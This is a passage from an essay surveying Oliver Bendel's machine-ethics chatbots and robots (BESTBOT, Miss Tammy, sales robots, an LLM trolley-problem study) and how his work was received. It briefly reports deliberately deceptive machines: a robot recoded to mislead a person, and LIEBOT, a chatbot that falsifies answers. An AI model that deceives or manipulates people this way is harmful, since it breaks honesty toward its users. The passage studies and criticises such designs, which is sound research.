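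Vanderelst and Winfield then changed one line of code. When the robot maximised *q*ₑ instead, it walked to the rewarded button itself and ignored the person. When it maximised −*q*ₕ, it waited until the person was heading for the right button and then pointed to the wrong one. The trick works because the person follows the robot's advice, as the robot's software assumes they will.

Schwegler programmed LIEBOT in Java rather than quickly converting its predecessor, GOODBOT, which ran on an existing chatbot engine. LIEBOT needs access to correct answers in order to falsify them. Vanderelst and Winfield conclude that engineers alone cannot prevent the misuse of ethical robots and that laws and regulation will be needed. A dishonest chatbot operator presents much the same problem.

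### BESTBOT and the camera

LIEBOT's most tangible result was another helpful chatbot, BESTBOT, which combines GOODBOT's purpose with LIEBOT's technology, including its connection to databases on the web. Bendel's slides from November 2017 also include plans for face recognition and an analysis of the user's keystrokes. According to dblp, he wrote his 2018 symposium paper on BESTBOT, "From GOODBOT to BESTBOT", alone. The project began in March 2018, the month of the symposium.

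The Decoder's *The chatbot dilemma* describes the resulting chatbot, BESTBOT, which estimates the user's emotional state from a camera image and typed text. If the user looks sad, it asks how they are. If the face and text do not match, it points this out, and like GOODBOT it can escalate as far as an emergency number. BESTBOT gives the text more weight than the face. This respects what people say about themselves, but it limits what the camera can add where it might help most, when someone in serious trouble types that everything is fine.

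BESTBOT follows an expanded version of GOODBOT's rules. It must not lie intentionally, must tell users when their facial expressions don't match their words, and must not pass users' data to third parties. It asks for consent before it uses the camera, and users can delete everything it has collected. Its developers think the benefits outweigh the risks under these conditions. *The Bestbot project* (Bendel, Studer and Richards, 2019) nevertheless calls it a moral machine "with some immoral implications", mainly because of concerns about privacy and people's control over their own data.

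Bendel gave The Decoder a stronger warning, saying he thinks it very unlikely that large companies would give users the same freedom to switch the system off and delete their data. Software that recognises faces and emotions can also be used to identify and monitor people, so a machine that looks moral can conceal an immoral one. Bendel also contributed *The uncanny return of physiognomy* to the 2018 symposium, though BESTBOT looks only for passing moods, not the lasting character that physiognomy claims to find in a face.

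Someone can consistently build a machine and warn about it, especially if they build machines to study them, but the warning undermines the case for using BESTBOT outside the university. If the benefits outweigh the risks only when users control their data, and companies are unlikely to grant that control, then a commercial BESTBOT would fail its developers' own test. GOODBOT avoids most of this problem because it has no camera, although it also collects personal details.

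### Miss Tammy

These early chatbots all followed rules that programmers had built in. An LLM generates its own sentences and already has some moral limits set by its maker, so a designer has to work differently. *Miss Tammy as a Use Case for Moral Prompt Engineering* (Rellstab and Bendel, 2025) describes a version of ChatGPT meant to help pupils aged 14 to 16 resolve conflicts, especially online. "Moral prompt engineering" is Bendel's term for steering an LLM's conduct through written moral rules in its instructions and accompanying documents, without retraining it.

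Many of Bendel's recent chatbots took only a few hours to make, according to Robophilosophy's *22 Chatbots and Voice Assistants*, but Miss Tammy took months. Myriam Rellstab built it for her bachelor's thesis, on a project budget of at most 500 dollars. The name plays on "taming", with the model as the lion. Rellstab and Bendel admit that the comparison is somewhat misleading, since training may stop a lion from eating its tamer but does not make the lion moral.

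The moral rules come from netiquettes, codes of conduct for polite behaviour online. Rellstab searched dozens of Swiss school websites and chose netiquettes that were clear, short and concrete. They guide Miss Tammy's own conduct and its judgments of how pupils treat one another. Rellstab also added a list of questions that pupils might ask and 50 instructions, including one to encourage respectful communication and another to offer strategies against cyberbullying.

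The chatbot can also consult sample dialogues. In one, a teacher objects to pupils using TikTok in class, and a pupil points out that the teacher keeps checking a phone too. The teacher admits this was wrong and suggests they agree on rules together. The instructions field has a length limit, so Rellstab put the dialogues and netiquette files in a separate store from which the model retrieves material when it answers.

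Twenty pupils from two classes at a Swiss school took part in the test, with one group using Miss Tammy and the other using the standard GPT-4o model. On a scale from 0 to 6, Miss Tammy averaged 5.38 for politeness and appropriateness, against 4.47 for GPT-4o. The share of clearly worded answers was 98.33 per cent for Miss Tammy and 88.33 per cent for GPT-4o. The answers were about equally long, at 232 and 240 words.

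Rellstab and Bendel call Miss Tammy "significantly better" at polite and appropriate answers, but they report no statistical test. The clarity percentages would fit 59 and 53 clear answers out of 60, a gap of six. Different pupils used the two models, so some of the difference between the models may come from the groups. The results are encouraging for such a cheap project, but Rellstab and Bendel say that the chatbots need testing with larger groups over a longer period.

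Rellstab and Bendel consider the netiquettes the essential component, but the test also cannot show how much the netiquettes contributed, because it did not compare Miss Tammy with a version that had the 50 instructions and no netiquettes. The published figures also do not measure whether pupils settled their conflicts, which was the chatbot's purpose. Polite answers may help pupils do so but do not guarantee it.

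Miss Tammy is less predictable than a decision tree, because an LLM can answer the same question differently each time. The platform can also change. ChatGPT's building tool altered Rellstab's finished instructions, and at the beginning of 2025 the stored documents disappeared from many custom versions of ChatGPT, so Miss Tammy had to be rebuilt after the pupils had tested it.

Rellstab and Bendel also raise the objection that pupils cannot choose or assess the ethical standards themselves, which might call their autonomy into question. A human coach could also impose standards, but could respond better to a pupil's reservations and reconsider. Bendel had suggested giving the vacuum cleaner a menu that lets owners adjust its morality. Miss Tammy has no such menu, so a 15-year-old who thinks a school's netiquette is unfair can argue with the chatbot but cannot change its rules.

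## Did the symposia bring his work to an international audience?

The symposia gave Bendel a regular audience outside the German-speaking countries. The organisers accepted at least one of his papers every year from 2019 to 2025. It is much harder to show that English-speaking researchers used his work. A large survey of machine ethics cites only his German handbook, and a paper from Bristol mentions the annotated decision trees in half a sentence. Some of his clearest recognition in English came from a book chapter and a keynote in Vienna, neither of which obviously resulted from the symposia.

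### From moral machines to well-being

After 2018, Bendel mostly took part in symposia on AI and well-being. Takashi Kido of Teikyo University in Japan organised these with Keiki Takadama, then at the University of Electro-Communications. Kido (2025), in *Human-Compatible AI and AI-Powered Science*, calls for AI systems that serve human happiness and growth as well as efficiency. This subject is broader than machine ethics, and Bendel's topics broadened too. In his 2019 paper, he asked whether a robot tax, a basic income or "basic property" could solve the social problems of automation, which is a question about policy rather than a machine's own decisions. He shared first place in that year's awards with two other researchers and their teams, according to Robophilosophy's *Best Presentation Awards at AAAI 2022 Spring Symposium*.

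Bendel had two papers ready for a symposium on AI in healthcare when the pandemic stopped the meeting planned for March 2020. One, written with Alina Gasser and Joel Siebenmann, was about robots that work close to patients in nursing homes. He wrote the other alone, about care robots with sexual assistance functions. The organisers postponed the symposium several times and rescheduled it for March 2021, the same week that Bendel's group presented HAPPY HEDGEHOG at another symposium.

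In 2022 Bendel returned to Stanford for a partly online meeting. Robophilosophy's *About Manipulative Robots in Retail* reports that he and Martin Spathelf took second place in the presentation awards for SPACE THEA, a voice assistant meant to show empathy to astronauts on their way to Mars. He and Liliana Margarida Dos Santos Alves came third with a study of sales robots.

At the 2023 meeting, in a hotel at San Francisco's airport, Bendel and Lea Peier had a paper on how Swiss customers react to bar robots. He gave two talks when the series returned to Stanford in 2024. According to Robophilosophy's *AAAI 2026 Spring Symposium Series*, one was about Be My AI, a GPT-4 feature in the app Be My Eyes, and the other, based on a paper with Stefanie Hauske, was about customised chatbots for people who organise their own learning. In 2025, in Burlingame, he had one paper on Miss Tammy and another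 on the trolley problem. The reviewers gave the trolley paper a special award, and three bachelor's students presented it while Bendel was in Italy (Robophilosophy's *Revisiting the Trolley Problem for AI*). Kido and Takadama also chaired a symposium in 2026, this time on AI and human creativity, but it is unclear whether Bendel took part.

Most of this record comes from Robophilosophy, which is Bendel's own blog although it refers to him in the third person. It is not the website of the Robophilosophy conferences, which Aarhus University started. The papers are easy to confirm in published proceedings, but the blog's praise for the symposia needs more caution. The blog calls the series "legendary", and *Continuation of the AAAI Spring Symposia* describes the meetings as among the most important in the world for discussing the ethics of robots and AI. The awards are weaker evidence than they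 may sound, since each came from a single small symposium.

The symposia helped Bendel's students reach an audience abroad. Dos Santos Alves and Myriam Rellstab, who built Miss Tammy, both presented work from their degree theses there.

### Should a sales robot manipulate customers?

In *Should Social Robots in Retail Manipulate Customers?*, Bendel and Dos Santos Alves (2022) ask whether robots that advise customers in shops should use tricks to secure a purchase, as some human salespeople do. The paper is connected to a master's thesis that Bendel supervised, Dos Santos Alves's *Manipulation by humanoid consulting and sales hardware robots from an ethical perspective*. Its main question is whether a company may intentionally program such robots with techniques that influence what people buy. Dos Santos Alves divided this into five smaller questions and answered them with a literature review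 and a survey of potential customers of all ages.

Bendel and Dos Santos Alves recommend honest robots and call them "a win-win situation for all concerned". This is a useful argument for persuading companies, but it makes the case for honesty depend on sales. Suppose a trick sells ten extra pairs of shoes in every hundred conversations. The honest robot is better for the shop only if the trick drives away customers worth more to the shop than those ten sales. A survey can show how people expect to react to a manipulative robot, but not how many would buy the shoes, because manipulation often works without the customer noticing. If the trick were profitable, exploiting customers this way would still be wrong, but honesty would no longer benefit everyone.

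Bendel's earlier method would work better against some of these tricks than others. A designer could forbid the robot to claim falsely that an item is the last one in stock, since the robot can check this in a database. A rule against flattery would be much harder to write, because a compliment about a pair of shoes may also be good advice.

### Three language models and the trolley problem

Bendel's 2016 method avoided choices between human lives by restricting what the machine had to decide. In 2025, he helped to study the best-known example of such a choice, the trolley problem. A runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone intervenes, in which case one other person dies.

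In *Revisiting the Trolley Problem for AI* (2025), Hatemo, Weickhardt and colleagues used three versions of the problem. In the "switch" version, pulling a lever sends the trolley onto a side track where one person stands. In the "loop" version, the side track leads back to the five people, so the trolley stops only because it hits the one person. In the "footbridge" version, someone has to push a large man off a bridge into the trolley's path.

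The students gave these dilemmas to small versions of three openly available LLMs: LLaMA, Mistral and Qwen. Each had seven or eight billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training, so larger models might behave differently. The students prompted each model to answer as a particular person. Combining 71 ages, six nationalities and two genders produced 852 personas. Native speakers translated the prompts, so a French persona received its dilemma in French. Another LLM then classified the answers by whether the persona had intervened, with some human checking.

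For comparison, Hatemo and colleagues used people's answers from the Moral Machine website, a large online experiment on moral dilemmas. The number of people who had answered all three versions ranged from 1,492 in Spain to 13,056 in the United States. About 69 per cent of the participants were men, and most were young.

The table gives the percentage of answers in favour of intervening, with the three versions combined. The figures for the models are the human figures plus the differences that Hatemo and colleagues report.

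| Nationality | People | Mistral | LLaMA | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American | 73.6 | 83.3 | 83.4 | 64.5 |
| Brazilian | 70.4 | 91.1 | 76.6 | 42.1 |
| French | 72.7 | 54.0 | 87.7 | 31.6 |
| German | 69.8 | 79.7 | 66.6 | 69.2 |
| Russian | 66.6 | 88.4 | 80.2 | 65.5 |
| Spanish | 70.7 | 82.9 | 66.5 | 38.8 |

Mistral usually intervened more often than people did, and Qwen less often. People's intervention rates differed by only 7 percentage points from the lowest country to the highest, but Mistral's differed by 37 and Qwen's by almost 38. The biggest gap between people and a model was in the switch version, where 90.5 per cent of French participants pulled the lever but only 20 per cent of Qwen's French personas did.

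Gender usually mattered less, though the models could reverse its effect. Russian women were slightly more likely to intervene than Russian men (70.1 against 65.7 per cent), but in Mistral's responses the women intervened in about 81 per cent of cases and the men in about 96 per cent.

Hatemo and colleagues conclude that the models may be biased, and they suspect the training data or the later fine-tuning. A simpler explanation for part of the result is that they prompted the model to take on a persona "with all the typical stereotypes of this persona", so a model that gave a stereotyped answer was following its instructions. The experiment shows what the models produce when someone asks for a stereotypical French person, but not that they would treat a French user differently.

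The design also cannot separate the effect of nationality from that of language, because each nationality had its own translation. Giving the French persona its dilemma in English as well would have helped. Hatemo and colleagues present the one French prompt in the paper as an example of the switch version, but it describes the footbridge. This adds to the doubt, though the mistake is probably in the paper and not in the experiment, because Mistral's French personas answered the two versions very differently. The paper reports no statistical tests. With 142 personas for each nationality, a gap of 70 points is clearly not chance, but a gap of a few points could be.

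The paper is hard to reconcile with Bendel's objection to machines that count or rank human victims. It measures the models against the average human answer and describes them as intervening too much or too little, but on his view even a perfect match with public opinion would not entitle a machine to choose. The results could still support his approach of restricting the task. If a few words about nationality can change the answer so much, that is a good reason to keep such decisions away from these models.

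The paper also credits Bendel with being the first to consider applying trolley scenarios to self-driving cars, in 2012. Bendel co-wrote the paper, and its only support for this claim is his own conference abstract from 2013.

### Who cites the Stanford papers?

A paper can reach an audience without influencing it. The evidence of influence would be stronger if another researcher built a machine from an annotated decision tree, tested one, or argued against the method.

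*Implementations in Machine Ethics* (2020), by Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues, surveys attempts to build ethical machines but cites none of Bendel's symposium papers. The team searched eight databases, then followed up references and other work by the same first authors, and ended up with 49 papers describing 48 machines. The only work by Bendel in the reference list is his *Handbuch Maschinenethik* (2019), which the survey cites once, as one of four examples of theoretical work. All five authors worked at the University of Zurich, so even this citation is little evidence of readers outside the German-speaking countries.

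Tolmeijer and colleagues' survey could not include LIEBOT because it left out work that "focuses on unethical behavior to explore ethics (e.g., a lying program)". That describes LIEBOT exactly, though they do not name it. The limit is reasonable for a survey of ethical machines, but it excludes half of what Bendel does.

LADYBIRD's absence from the survey is harder to explain. The survey includes systems that exist only on paper if they are described in enough detail to build, and it includes Azad-Manjiri's program for learning decision trees. The search may have missed Bendel's papers, since it required the word "implementation" and returned only four results from AAAI's database. But Tolmeijer and colleagues also checked the related work of the papers they found, so they would probably have found Bendel's work if those papers had cited it often.

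Sivill (2019), in *Ethical and Statistical Considerations in Models of Moral Judgments*, cites the 2016 paper. Sivill, a computer scientist at the University of Bristol, built a statistical model that predicted with 82 per cent accuracy how people choose between victims in a simulated car accident. Sivill cites Bendel's paper and one other in a sentence about top-down approaches, in which designers give a machine its moral rules in advance. The sentence states that the debate over the best ethical theory complicates these approaches and that researchers have interpreted it in different ways. The citation is not very apt, because Bendel's procedure lets a designer finish a tree without choosing a theory. It is also only a passing mention, since Sivill neither describes nor uses the trees.

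Two works are too few to measure Bendel's whole reception, and other researchers may have made more use of the trees. The accounts of the symposia in AAAI's magazine are poor evidence of outside interest because they come from the organisers. *Reports on the 2018 AAAI Spring Symposium Series* covers only five of that year's seven symposia, and its abstract names no individual speakers.

Limited access may have been part of the problem. According to Robophilosophy, AAAI did not make the whole 2018 volume, which contains the BESTBOT paper, freely available until the summer of 2021. From 2019 the organisers of each symposium had to arrange their own proceedings. Bendel made several later papers freely available online himself, including those on care robots, SPACE THEA and sales robots.

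### Other routes to English-speaking readers

Bendel had other ways to reach these readers, some of which predated his link with Stanford. His English article on driver assistance systems and animals appeared in 2014. His chapter on surgical, therapeutic, nursing and sex robots followed in 2015 in *Machine Medical Ethics*, edited by van Rysewyk and Pontier. In the chapter, he classifies medical machines by where they work, what they do and their stage of development. He also asks whether the ethics of such machines can be a field separate from machine ethics and applied ethics, and argues that a medical machine should ideally respect and preserve people's autonomy.

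The editors describe these arguments in a full paragraph of their preface, more attention than he gets from either Sivill or the survey. The book came out before he had spoken at Stanford, and it placed his work alongside that of well-known contributors, including Michael and Susan Leigh Anderson and the philosophers Mark Coeckelbergh and David Gunkel.

The Cracow conference on LIEBOT, later in 2016, is the most plausible case of a contact from the Stanford symposia bringing Bendel a new audience. Its proceedings came from the university of Bipin Indurkhya, who co-chaired Bendel's first symposium, but nothing proves that the symposium led to the conference.

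English-language press articles about his work may have first been written for German-speaking readers. The Decoder's article on his chatbots still has a German caption under one picture, which suggests that it is a translation.

The best independent evidence of Bendel's standing abroad is the programme of the 2018 Robophilosophy conference, the University of Vienna's *Envisioning Robots in Society* (2018). Bendel gave one of the ten keynotes, on 15 February, about six weeks before that year's Spring Symposia. The other keynote speakers included Joanna Bryson, who had also contributed to the 2016 symposium, and Hiroshi Ishiguro, the Japanese engineer known for his humanlike robots. Bendel spoke about moral problems with service robots, such as collisions and surveillance, and presented a draft document in which patients could state whether and how they wanted a robot to treat or care for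 them. He defended the idea but acknowledged that such instructions might conflict with the business interests of a hospital or nursing home, or even with the patient's own interests.

It is not clear why he was invited. Coeckelbergh, one of the organisers, had written the chapter that follows Bendel's in the medical collection. Bendel's biography in the programme mentions about 250 scientific contributions and names three of his books, all in German, but does not mention the AAAI symposia.
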